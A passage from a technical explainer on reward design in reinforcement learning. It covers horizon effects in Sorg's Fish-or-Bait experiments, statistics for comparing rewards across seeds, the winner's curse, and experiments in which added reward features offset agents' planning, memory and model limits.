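| 26,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 560 |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 1,340 | 860 |
| 40,000 | 1,600 | 2,080 | 1,600 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,820 | 2,340 |

At horizons of 40,000 steps or more, the faster learner leads by 480 in objective return, close to the 450 that Sorg observed. The faster learner starts fishing about 6,500 steps earlier, and the lead is what it earns in that time. The lead stops growing once both agents are fishing.

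The measured advantage of the better reward therefore depends on the accumulation function. Over 50,000 steps, a lead of 450 is 0.009 per step. If both agents kept fishing at the same rate forever, their long-run averages would be equal, and a designer who used that measure, or who looked only at the last few episodes, would see no gain. To a designer who discounted from the first step at γ = 0.99, fishing would be worth almost nothing, because its reward would be 12,000 steps away.

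The agent with the objective reward is slow to take up fishing because it takes too long to learn that fishing is better, not because it discounts future reward. At γ = 0.99, a steady 0.074 per step has a discounted value of about 7.4 and a steady 0.04 has a value of 4, so the agent should prefer fish once fully trained.

### Optimal for which agent?

The switch at 26,000 also depends on how often the agent acts at random, which was 10% of the time in the original setting. Sorg found that the more often the agent acted at random, the longer the horizon had to be before the optimal reward favoured fishing. Random actions are especially harmful to an agent that fishes, because one of them is to eat the bait. The two corners are at least five moves apart, so if the agent chooses evenly among its six actions when it acts at random, it will eat the worm on at least 8% of its trips in the original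 setting, and on at least 35% if half its actions are random.

The environment and the objective also matter. If a fish were worth 0.5 instead of 1.0, fishing would return 0.037 per step in the rough model, less than worms return, and no horizon would be long enough to justify it.

A much larger test found a similar sensitivity to the agent's settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues trained Q-learners with 5,196 reward functions on a variant of the food-and-water grid described earlier. They scored each reward function by the undiscounted total of steps on which the animal was not hungry across all 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed only the agent's discount factor and ranked the reward functions again. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings.

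One of these reward functions gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Under the same designer's objective, it led to an average score of about 94,000 with γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99, over 1,000 further runs at each setting.

If a researcher tunes the reward with one algorithm and then tests a second algorithm on it, the second may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues point out the same problem with removing a component from an algorithm to see whether it was useful. Performance may drop only because the researchers tuned the reward for the complete version.

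## Repeated runs and the reliability of a measured gain

Two runs of the same agent with the same reward can end with very different scores. Chance affects the environment, the agent's random actions and, in agents built on neural networks, the initial weights and the order of the training data. A program's random number generator starts from a number called the *seed*, so many papers call a run a seed. If a designer changes the delivery robot's reward and the next run scores higher, the gain may be due to the new reward or to chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote.

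### Means and intervals

Suppose five runs of the robot give 22, 25, 19, 24 and 20 deliveries, with a mean of 22. The *standard deviation* s describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean, and here it is about 2.5. The *standard error*, s/√n for n runs, describes how far the mean itself typically falls from the true expected score, and here it is about 1.1. A 95% *confidence interval* is then

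mean ± t · s/√n

The factor t is 2.78 for five runs and approaches 1.96 as n grows. The interval here runs from 18.8 to 25.2. If the scores are roughly normal, about 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true expected score.

More runs narrow the confidence interval for the mean but don't reduce the variation between runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends reporting the interval when the purpose is to compare methods, because the standard deviation measures the variation between runs rather than the uncertainty in the mean. A bare ± sign is ambiguous because "22 ± 2.5", "22 ± 1.1" and "22 ± 3.2" could all describe the robot's five runs, using the standard deviation, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval respectively.

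Now suppose five runs with a new reward average 25 deliveries, with the same spread. The standard error of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.7 to 6.7. Because this interval includes zero, the 14% increase in the average is compatible with no real improvement.

Using the same seeds for both agents can narrow the interval if the seeds tend to help or hurt both alike. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares agents this way over 50 shared seeds and averages the 50 differences. It computes its intervals with the *bootstrap*, which draws 50 seeds at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recomputes the mean difference. It repeats this 50,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, which helps because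 reinforcement learning scores are often skewed.

Agarwal and colleagues made the bootstrap a standard recommendation in 2021. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that they paired it with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. When they reanalysed results on a set of Atari video games, several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed. The interquartile mean is less suitable for judging a reward by expected objective return, because it can hide failures. If a reward makes the robot useless in one run out of five, the interquartile mean drops those runs, but the designer wants the score to reflect them.

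A very small number of runs can also give a misleadingly narrow interval. *CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. On average, the interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, three runs happened to give similar results that differed from those of the other 17.

### The 2010 protocol

In the first experiment of their 2010 paper, Sorg and colleagues searched at each planning depth for the agent reward with the highest mean objective return over 10,000 steps. They then evaluated that reward and the objective reward for 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials, to approximate the long-run average.

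Judging the chosen reward on new runs is good practice, because a score that won the search by luck doesn't carry over to them. The change in length creates another error, since the best reward over 10,000 steps may not be the best over 200,000. But this error can only make the chosen reward worse than the best one available, so it biases the result against the paper's claim.

The paper's results tables give ± values without a definition, as does the chapter of Sorg's thesis that repeats the experiments. A rough calculation that appears in neither work narrows the possibilities. In one table, an agent that acts at random eats 0.0060 worms per step, with a ± value of 0.0000246. Over 200,000 steps, that is 1,200 worms, plus or minus about 5. Counts of chance events typically vary by about the square root of their average, so the standard deviation between runs should be about 35 worms, and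 the printed value is far too small to be that. The standard error over 200 runs would be about 2.5 worms and half the width of a 95% interval about 5, so the value is probably one of these.

The answer hardly affects the paper's conclusions, because in those tables the gain from the reward chosen for each environment is more than ten times the larger of the two ± values.

### The best of many noisy candidates

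If a designer tests 1,000 rewards that all lead to exactly 25 deliveries a day in expectation, the one with the highest measured average will appear to lead to more than 25, because the designer picked it for its high measurement. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives the tuning of *hyperparameters* (settings such as the learning rate) as an example, and notes that the bias is largest when many candidates are close to the best.

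If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement, under its assumptions and with fresh data for the selection, as

(1 − h²) · σ_w · κ

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, κ is the expected maximum of as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are candidates, and h² is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences. The winner's lead is entirely luck when h² is 0, and the overstatement shrinks to zero as h² rises to 1.

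The problem gets worse when a designer accepts only changes that appear to help. Suppose a new reward lowers the true score by e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. If the designer adopts the reward only when it measures better than the old one, the measurement error in adopted cases averages about 1.53e. The adopted reward then appears, on average, to raise the score by about half of e, despite the true loss.

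In Fish-or-Bait, Sorg searched 59,319 agent rewards at every horizon but only a single added constant for the objective reward, so there were many chances for an agent reward to score highest by luck. The calculation below, which is not Sorg's, gives an upper bound on how much this selection could have inflated the optimal reward's score.

Take the worst case, in which all N candidates have the same expected return and the reported score is the same n-run average that picked the winner. If single runs have standard deviation σ, each average has an error with standard deviation τ = σ/√n, and with 200 runs the error is roughly normal. Let M be the largest of the N errors. For any positive number t,

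exp(t · E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t · M)] ≤ N · exp(t²τ²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward. The second holds because the largest of N positive terms can't exceed their sum, and exp(t²τ²/2) is the expected value of each term. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tτ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/τ, so

E[M] ≤ σ · √(2 ln N / n)

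For N = 59,319 and n = 200, this is about 0.33σ. The derivation doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent.

For horizons of 40,000 steps or more, the optimal reward led by about 450. Selection alone could produce that lead only if σ were at least 1,360, which is implausible. In the earlier break-even model, a 50,000-step run earns 2,000 from worms, or 2,820 from fishing if the first 12,000 steps are spent learning. Even if the runs were split evenly between the two, σ would be only 410 and the bias at most about 140.

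The lead at horizons up to 25,000 steps is less certain. Sorg describes it as small and doesn't report the spread between runs. If σ were 30, selection alone could produce a lead of up to 10 on totals of around 1,000 or less. The optimal reward led at all of those horizons, but selection bias could also explain this, because each horizon had its own search, biased in the same direction.

The bound depends much more on the number of runs than on the number of candidates. Doubling the number of candidates would raise it only from 0.33σ to 0.34σ. With three runs per candidate instead of 200, it would be 2.7σ.

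### Fresh runs and equal tuning

The designer can remove this bias by discarding the search scores and rerunning the winner and the baseline with new seeds. If each Fish-or-Bait candidate received 200 runs, the search at one horizon took almost 12 million runs, and the new comparison would add only 400.

Fresh runs correct the winning setting's score, but researchers may still have chosen the wrong setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Patterson and colleagues, measures how much true performance is lost to such mistakes. They first estimated the performance of every hyperparameter setting from 250 runs in each environment. They then simulated researchers who had only three runs per setting and chose the one that looked best. The loss approached zero as the number of runs grew. With few runs, it was several times larger when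 the researchers tuned each environment separately than when they chose one setting for all environments.

Both sides of a comparison also need the same amount of tuning. Sorg's search for the best constant made the tuning more equal, but the agent with the objective reward still had far fewer candidates. A stricter test would give that agent 59,319 combinations too, for example 39 values each of the learning rate, the exploration rate and the initial estimates. If its score then matched the other agent's, the earlier gain would have come from tuning in general rather than from using a separate reward.

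Choosing which run to report can introduce the same bias. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a system answers questions from retrieved documents, takes every result from the last training step rather than from the best intermediate version. For its detailed tests, it uses the median of three runs.

Finally, the interval should be for the difference between the two agents and adjusted for the number of comparisons. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by that number. Fish-or-Bait has 50 horizons, so an overall error rate of 5% would require a 99.9% interval at each one.

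### Language models and the cost of repetition

Reinforcement learning is now a common stage in training language models, where repeating a run can be very expensive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs a claimed improvement needs. Under the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain), the number for each side is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

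where δ is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation between training runs. With a measured σ of about 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points needs 16 runs on each side, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs about 100.

These numbers depend heavily on σ, which varies widely between projects. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, with three seeds per condition. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for its larger model and 0.7 to 1.0 for its smaller one. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs differed by about 1.6 points on one group of tests and 2.0 on another. If σ is 1 point, four runs are enough by the formula to detect a gain of 2 points. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the seed, and found that the variation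 between training runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which ignores differences between runs. Earlier comparisons of training recipes in that project had relied on differences too small to distinguish from this noise. Researchers therefore have to measure σ in their own project before deciding how many runs are enough.

Three runs can be too few to establish a gain, even when the same method scores higher in all of them. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two starting points for reinforcement learning on a model that handles images and text. One averaged 69.58% (standard deviation 0.19 points) and the other 67.47% (standard deviation 1.08 points), and the first scored higher in every run. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.5 to 4.7 points, which includes zero.

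*Why2Speak* (2026) is closer to the subject here, because it compares two reward functions. One rewarded accuracy and the other faithful reasoning, and the researchers measured how strongly the trained model's behaviour depended on its reasoning:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

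The means differ by about 0.056, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.055, so the data don't show which reward is better. Yet every run's result was statistically significant by its own internal test. Such a test shows that one trained model has some property, not that training with the same reward again would produce it.

A trained language model's score also varies between evaluations, because the model usually samples its answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each without retraining them and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. One of its tests has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds about 3 points. Averaging over more evaluations of the same trained model reduces this noise but doesn't show how much a new training run would differ.

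### Rewards fitted to one learner

Running the same agent more times cannot show whether a reward would work with a different agent. Booth and colleagues studied this problem with the Hungry-Thirsty task, their version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues introduced. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and, as in the original, cannot eat while thirsty.

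An agent reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded rewards that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left the 5,196 rewards mentioned earlier. They trained ten Q-learners with each reward in each setting.

The near-zero correlation between the reward rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was typical. The rankings for 0.99 and 0.5 had a correlation of 0.04, and those for learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 had a correlation of 0.11. With a smaller set of 107 rewards and four different algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Noise probably accounts for some of this, because ten runs are too few to reliably order rewards that are nearly equal. Correlating the rankings from two separate sets of ten runs at the same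 setting would show how much.

Booth and colleagues reran the most extreme cases. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C, averaged over ten runs. They had picked this reward because the two scores were so far apart, so the gap was likely to be overestimated (the winner's curse). In 30 more runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, based on the midpoints of the published intervals. The gap shrank by almost half but remained statistically significant.

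They also asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the task, with a $10 bonus for the ten best results. All but one shaped the reward, although the algorithms could learn directly from the objective reward. Just over half submitted rewards that encoded the wrong task for at least some placements of the food and water. One participant reasoned about which states were better or worse and assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither, so the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

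Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. The study counted a reward as overfitted if any reward the participant had tried earlier scored at least 20,000 higher under any of three standard algorithms, averaged over ten runs. An earlier reward could meet this threshold by chance in any of several comparisons, so the 68% may be somewhat too high. Some cases were clear, though, such as the participant who abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

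Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define two rewards, one to state the problem and one as a setting of the learning algorithm. This is the Michigan group's distinction between objective reward and agent reward. Booth and colleagues argue that it is needed for fair evaluation and also speeds up learning.

### Learned rewards and new agents

A related failure can occur when a program learns the reward from people's preferences. The usual method trains an agent and a reward model together. The agent acts, a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, the model adjusts its reward to fit the comparisons, and the agent trains on the new reward. Researchers often judge the result by how well this first agent performs.

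In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the finished reward model could also train a new agent from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is known. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, with preferences generated from that true reward. They varied how much the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps.

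More training improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of a beginner's clumsy movements. McKinney and colleagues suggest that it was therefore a poor guide for an agent that started with random behaviour. The first agent had already passed that stage when it trained on the final version of the reward.

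Each amount of training had ten learned rewards, with five new agents trained on each. Agents that share a reward also share its defects, so these 50 runs are not independent tests of the method. If the rewards vary much in quality, the effective number of runs is closer to ten.

In a smaller grid world with two rooms, the reward model sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards to places the first agent had rarely visited. Some new agents did much better than the first agent, but nearly as many did much worse, earning almost no return. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor, while the first agents' scores hardly changed. Evaluating only the first agents would not have revealed the difference between the two methods.

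The effect of extra training did not appear in another, very simple grid world. McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies from small experiments may not work at larger scale.

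## What the gain shows: experiments on limited agents

Sorg and colleagues argue that the gain arises because a better reward makes up for a limit in the agent, and their 2010 paper supports this with five experiments. In each, they took an agent with a known limit, wrote reward features that might offset it, and searched for the best weights on those features and on the objective reward.

### Looking too few steps ahead

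The first four experiments use small grid worlds in which an agent looks for worms. The designer's score is the long-run average number of worms eaten per step. In the first world, the three rows of a 3-by-3 grid are dead-end corridors that connect only at the left. One worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors, with equal probability.

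This agent sees everything, including the worm, and learns the map by counting what each action leads to, but it is limited in how far ahead it can plan. The longest trip takes six moves, eating takes another step, and the reward arrives one step later, so the agent has to look 8 steps ahead to plan for a worm from anywhere. With less lookahead, it sometimes has to move at random, like the two-step planner in the six-cell corridor.

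The added feature rewards actions that the agent has not tried recently. If it last took this action in this state c steps ago, the feature equals

1 − 1/c

An action repeated after one step earns a bonus of 0, after two steps 0.5, and after ten steps 0.9. An agent that can't foresee a worm therefore heads for the places it has gone longest without visiting, and eventually a worm comes within its planning range. The bonus never fades, which matters because the worm keeps moving. Sorg and colleagues note that earlier work on exploration bonuses and reward shaping aimed for quick convergence to a final behaviour, whereas this agent does best if it never stops exploring.

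They searched for the best weights separately at each depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bonus added nothing, because that agent ignores its reward and moves at random. It also added nothing at depths 8 and 9, where the objective reward already produces the best possible behaviour. In this layout, that means eating one worm every 6⅓ steps, or 0.158 per step. At depths 1 to 7 the bonus helped a lot, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of lookahead would have.

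### Hidden food

The second experiment keeps the corridors but hides the worm until the agent stands on it. The agent now plans without a depth limit, but its memory is limited. It treats its current observation (its location, whether it is hungry, and whether a worm is there) as the whole state, so it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

With the objective reward, the agent ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in a run of 200,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate 0.0060 per step, or about 1,200 per run.

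Sorg reports that the agent with the objective reward tends to get stuck exploring the same location. He doesn't fully explain why, but the agent's design suggests a mechanism. Until the agent finds its first worm, it values every plan at zero, so it moves at random. If it then finds a worm at the end of the top corridor, its counts imply some chance of a worm each time it enters that cell, and no chance at ends where it has never seen one. So it steps out of the cell and back in. But the next worm is in another corridor and will stay there until the agent eats it, so every attempt fails. Each failure lowers the estimated chance without bringing it to zero, so the agent still prefers that cell to the other ends. A random agent can't get stuck in this way, because it learns nothing from finding a worm.

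With the recency bonus, the agent ate 0.0745 worms per step. The best weights were 0.989 on the bonus and 0.147 on eating. Sorg explains that the bonus must both encourage exploration and outweigh a model that keeps predicting food nearby.

The reference agent in this experiment does better still, eating 0.1153 worms per step, because it remembers which ends it has visited since its last meal and plans accordingly. That figure agrees with a calculation from the layout. Neighbouring ends are five moves apart, and the outer two are six moves apart. From an outer end, the best search checks the middle first and takes 6 steps if the worm is there and 11 if not. From the middle, it takes 6 or 12. The average over the three ends is 8⅔ steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step, compared with about 13.4 steps per worm for the agent with the recency bonus.

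### A model that is wrong in one place

The next two experiments give the agent unlimited planning depth but a model that can't represent part of its world. In Dark Room, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners, and the agent's moves fail 10% of the time. A dark room in the centre covers two cells that the agent's location sensor can't tell apart. The agent with the objective reward never learned to cross it. It repeatedly went in and came out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other.

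In Windy, a large fan blows the agent away from the worm, wherever the worm is. Any action in the fan's cell fails 95% of the time. The agent's model assumes that the agent's next location doesn't depend on where the worm is, so it mixes the two wind directions and doesn't capture that the wind is always against the agent. The agent tries to push through the fan, although walking around it is quicker.

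The feature that helps in both worlds measures how wrong the model has recently been. After each step, the agent compares what happened with the probability its model gave to each outcome, and keeps a moving average of the errors. Errors from ordinary randomness average out to zero. If the model correctly gives a slip a probability of 0.1, the error is −0.1 nine times in ten and +0.9 once in ten. But suppose that in the dark room the model gives a 0.3 chance of coming out at the bottom, and the agent comes out at the top ten times in a row. The average error for "bottom" then drifts to about −0.2. The feature squares these averages, so a negative weight on it penalizes the agent for going where the model fails.

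A new agent's model is poor everywhere, so the penalty alone could discourage it from learning a better one. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a bonus for rarely tried actions, which fades as the agent gains experience. In Dark Room the best weights were 0.267 on eating, −0.963 on model error and 0.047 on the bonus.

The table gives worms per step over 200,000 steps. The last column is the share of the gap closed, which is the gain from the new reward divided by the difference between the reference agent and the agent with the objective reward.

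| World | Random | Objective reward | Best reward found | Reference agent | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden food | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 | 65% |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 | 99% |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 | 96% |

These percentages aren't comparable, because the reference agents differ. The reference agent for hidden food has no relevant limit, while the one for Dark Room is only the best agent that avoids the dark room. Sorg says that an unbounded agent would probably walk through the room, but he didn't build one, so 0.0903 is a lower bound on the best possible performance. The new reward closed 99% of the gap to the best agent that takes the detour, and a smaller, unknown share of the gap to the optimum. In Windy the reference agent also takes the detour, but there the detour is the efficient route.

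The averages for the objective reward probably also combine two kinds of run. If the ± value printed for Windy is half the width of a 95% interval, individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.033, as large as their mean. A third of the runs at 0.08 and the rest at 0.01 would produce the same mean and spread. If so, the agent with the objective reward sometimes found the detour, and the new reward made it do so reliably.

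The weights carried over from one world to the other. The reward tuned for Dark Room scored 0.0782 in Windy, closing 91% of the gap there, and the reward tuned for Windy scored 0.0896 in Dark Room. A rounded version with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05 also carried over, scoring 0.0801 in Windy. These results make it less likely that the search had merely fitted the weights to one map. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary, and the two worlds have a lot in common, since each has one badly modelled spot and a good way around it. If the only route to the worm led through such a spot, the same penalty could keep the agent from eating at all.

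### Acrobot

The fifth experiment uses Acrobot, a standard test problem that the group did not design. A two-link arm hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent has to swing the arm's tip past a line one link's length above that joint. It can apply torque only at the joint between the links. The objective return is minus the number of steps the agent needs to do this 50 times, so slow learning lowers the return.

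The agent is a Q-learner. It estimates values from 48 overlapping grids that cut each dimension into k bins, because angles and speeds vary continuously and a table can't have an entry for every state. A small k lets the agent apply what it learns in one position to many others, but makes it harder to distinguish positions that differ in important ways. Sorg and colleagues repeated the experiment for different values of k, from 2 upward.

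The objective reward is −1 per step, which tells the agent nothing about its progress until it first reaches the line. The added feature is the height of the tip, h, which runs from −1 to 1 with the line at 0.5. At every resolution the best reward found was roughly

−0.1 + h

It improved the score at every resolution except k = 2, where the value estimates were too crude for the agent to use the height. The results are given in a graph without a table, and there is no unbounded agent for comparison, so the share of the gap closed is unknown.

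This reward would be risky for a more capable agent. It is positive for every step the tip spends above 0.1, and the Q-learner doesn't discount future rewards. If the motor could keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5, a perfect maximiser would hold it there and never finish. The Q-learner, however, finished faster than it did with the objective reward.

### From a gain to a limit

If a different reward raises expected objective return, then by definition the original agent was not maximising that return. It is much harder to infer from the gain which limit held the agent back.

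In the first two experiments, the same recency bonus helped an agent that could see everything but plan only a short way ahead, and one that could plan without limit but had no memory. A designer who saw only the gain couldn't tell whether to buy a faster processor or give the agent a better memory. Sorg and colleagues knew each agent's limit beforehand because they had built it in.

Better evidence comes from varying the suspected limit. The gain in the first experiment disappeared once the agent could plan 8 steps ahead, which links it to planning depth. In Acrobot the gain persisted as the resolution rose, so coarse resolution can't be the whole explanation. The learning algorithm is another likely cause, but the experiment did not vary it.

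The size of the gain doesn't measure how limited an agent is. The planner with depth 0 and the Acrobot agent with k = 2 were each the most restricted in their experiments, and neither gained anything. A designer who sees no improvement from a new reward may have an agent that doesn't need one or an agent too limited to benefit from one.

A new reward can also give the agent information or computation it lacked. The program has to store when it last took each action in each place to compute the recency bonus. The agent with hidden food had no such memory under the objective reward, so the comparison changes both its goal and its information. Sorg acknowledges that his thesis ignores how much computation the reward requires, and that a designer could in principle move all of the agent's computation into the reward. His extreme case is a reward of 0 for the action that some chosen policy would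 take and −1 for any other. An agent that looks one step ahead then follows that policy exactly. If the policy is good, the agent's score rises a great deal, but only because the designer already knew what to do.

The 2010 rewards are far from that extreme. They have two or three weights each, and most of their features don't refer to a particular map.

A new reward may not be the easiest fix. For the agent that got stuck, an occasional random action might have been enough, and the Michigan group's Q-learners already take such actions. The recency bonus scored more than 8,000 times as high as the objective reward but only about 12 times as high as moving at random, and the second comparison is a better measure of what the bonus contributed. In Acrobot, Sorg and colleagues found that, from many starting resolutions, improving the reward could help more than improving the resolution. They did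 not tune the learning rate or the exploration method in the same way.

### Weak and strong mitigation

In 2012, Bratman and colleagues directly addressed the time it takes to find a good reward. They say that a reward *weakly mitigates* an agent's limits if the agent earns a higher expected objective return with it than with the objective reward, however long the reward takes to find. All five of the 2010 experiments show weak mitigation.

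*Strong mitigation* includes the cost of the search. The designer has a fixed computing budget, say 1 millisecond per decision, and can spend it in two ways:

- all of it on planning with the objective reward, using the best planner that fits the budget;
- part of it on learning a better reward while the agent runs, and the rest on a cheaper planner that uses that reward.

Strong mitigation holds if the second option earns more. This is the more demanding test, but weak mitigation may be enough for a designer who finds a reward once and then uses it for years or in thousands of robots.

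In the simplest test by Bratman and colleagues, an agent foraged for 20,000 steps in a 5-by-3 grid, with planning depths from 3 to 11. At depth 5, every agent that learned a reward beat the one that planned with the objective reward, but also used more computing time. When agents were compared at equal computing time, learning a reward was better below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, and deeper planning was better above that. At depth 11, the agent with the objective reward acted optimally.

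Their other experiments used planners that simulate possible futures instead of working through all of them. One of these is UCT, which runs many simulated *trajectories* from the current position and favours the moves that have done well so far. These are the approximate budgets below which learning a reward was the better choice, when the planner received its model ready-made:

| Task | Time per decision |
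|---|---|
| Small foraging grid, exhaustive planning | 0.22 ms |
| Larger grid with pits, UCT | 8 ms |
| Grid with dark rooms and a wrong model, UCT | 2 ms |
| Taxi that collects and delivers passengers | 4 ms |

The times depend on the computers of 2012, but the pattern matches the first 2010 experiment, where the benefit disappeared as the planner improved. In the two larger grids, when the agent had to learn its own model, learning a reward gave the best results at every budget tested. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that encouraged exploration and so helped the agent learn its model faster.

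Learning a reward did not always help. In the taxi task, no single reward in the set helped much, because the taxi needs one subgoal before it picks up the passenger and another afterwards. A method that chose one reward for all situations did badly. A method that chose rewards according to the situation did well when the planner was given a model but poorly when the planner was still learning one, possibly because the planner's behaviour kept changing.

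The largest test was Othello, on 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 boards, against a fixed opponent that used UCT. The reward had one weight per square, 64 on the full-size board, and multiplied each weight by +1 for a black piece, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. With 500 trajectories of 25 moves each, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision. The agents that learned a reward still scored higher at equal computing time, because they played better with fewer and shorter trajectories.

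These results compare learning a reward to doing more planning of the same type. A game programmer with spare time would probably consider another option first.

### Rewards against leaf evaluation

Chess and Othello programs can't search to the end of the game. Since Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess, the usual remedy has been a *leaf evaluation*, an estimate of how good a position is, which the program adds where its search stops. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared this remedy with a new reward.

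Every leaf evaluation provably has an equivalent potential-based shaping reward, and vice versa, so the two methods share the same strengths and limits. Leaf evaluation does as well as any reward when the planner's only fault is limited depth, because an evaluation equal to the true value of each position corrects that fault completely. Unlike a general reward, it can't favour one of two routes to the same position.

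In the first 2010 experiment, planning depth is the agent's only important limit once it has learned the map, so a perfect leaf evaluation would make it optimal even at depth 1. The recency bonus did less than that, but it doesn't require the designer to know the true value of every position, which is about as hard as solving the problem.

Planners that rely on samples have other faults. *Sparse Sampling*'s estimates are noisy because it draws only a few possible outcomes for each action. It then takes the highest of several estimates, so it tends to overrate its options, much like a designer who trusts the best score from a search. UCT also keeps the results of bad moves from early trajectories in its averages, so a good path past a pit looks dangerous because some of the simulated walks along it fell in. These errors arise all along the plan, where a leaf evaluation has no direct effect.

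Sorg and colleagues tested both planners in random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits. With Sparse Sampling, which drew two outcomes per action, general rewards beat leaf evaluations at every depth tested. Even the true-value leaf evaluation performed worse at depth 3 than at depth 1, because the deeper search accumulated more sampling error. Results were similar for UCT, where general rewards brought play close to optimal at every depth tested, while leaf evaluations helped less with 15 steps of lookahead than with 5.

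The comparison in the mazes is somewhat uneven because the general reward had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf evaluation had only one per state. A table that large can come close to specifying a good policy move by move, as in the extreme case above, so some of the general reward's advantage may come from the extra numbers.

Sorg controlled for this in the Othello experiments in his thesis. Both methods used the same 64 weights, one per square. The only difference was that one method used the weighted count as a reward after each move, while the other used it as an evaluation at the end of the plan. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The opponent always planned as far ahead as the learning agent, but used the objective reward.

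| Moves ahead | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | The reward did no better than leaf evaluation |
| 16 | The reward beat every leaf evaluation tested |
| 32 | The best reward and the best leaf evaluation did not differ significantly |

The first two results fit the theory, since a two-move plan leaves little room for errors along the way. For the third, Sorg suggests that 100 trajectories are far too few for plans of 32 moves, and that the estimates were therefore too poor for either method to help. He expects the reward's advantage to return with more trajectories, but he did not test this. At 16 moves, the agent with its learned reward also played better than the best two-move agent, which used a leaf evaluation. Against the two-move opponent, the 16-move agent averaged about 0.94 points per game and the best two-move agent averaged 0.88.

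The 2012 Othello experiments included no agent with a leaf evaluation. Bratman and colleagues note that a learned reward can help UCT partly by providing a better evaluation where the search stops. Their result shows that learning 64 weights was a better use of computing time than more search, but the same weights in a leaf evaluation might have done as well at some of the depths they tested.

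## Methods for finding a better agent reward

The 2010 experiments used a search that treats the agent as a black box. The designer proposes a reward, trains or runs an agent with it, scores the agent by objective return, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. This works with any agent because it needs only the final score, but it soon requires a lot of computation.

### Search by simulation

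Each parameter added to the reward multiplies the number of candidates, and every candidate needs its own runs. With 39 possible values for each parameter, as in Fish-or-Bait, a reward with four parameters would have about 2.3 million candidates. A reward with a separate parameter for each of the 36 cells in the Fish-or-Bait grid would have about 10⁵⁷.

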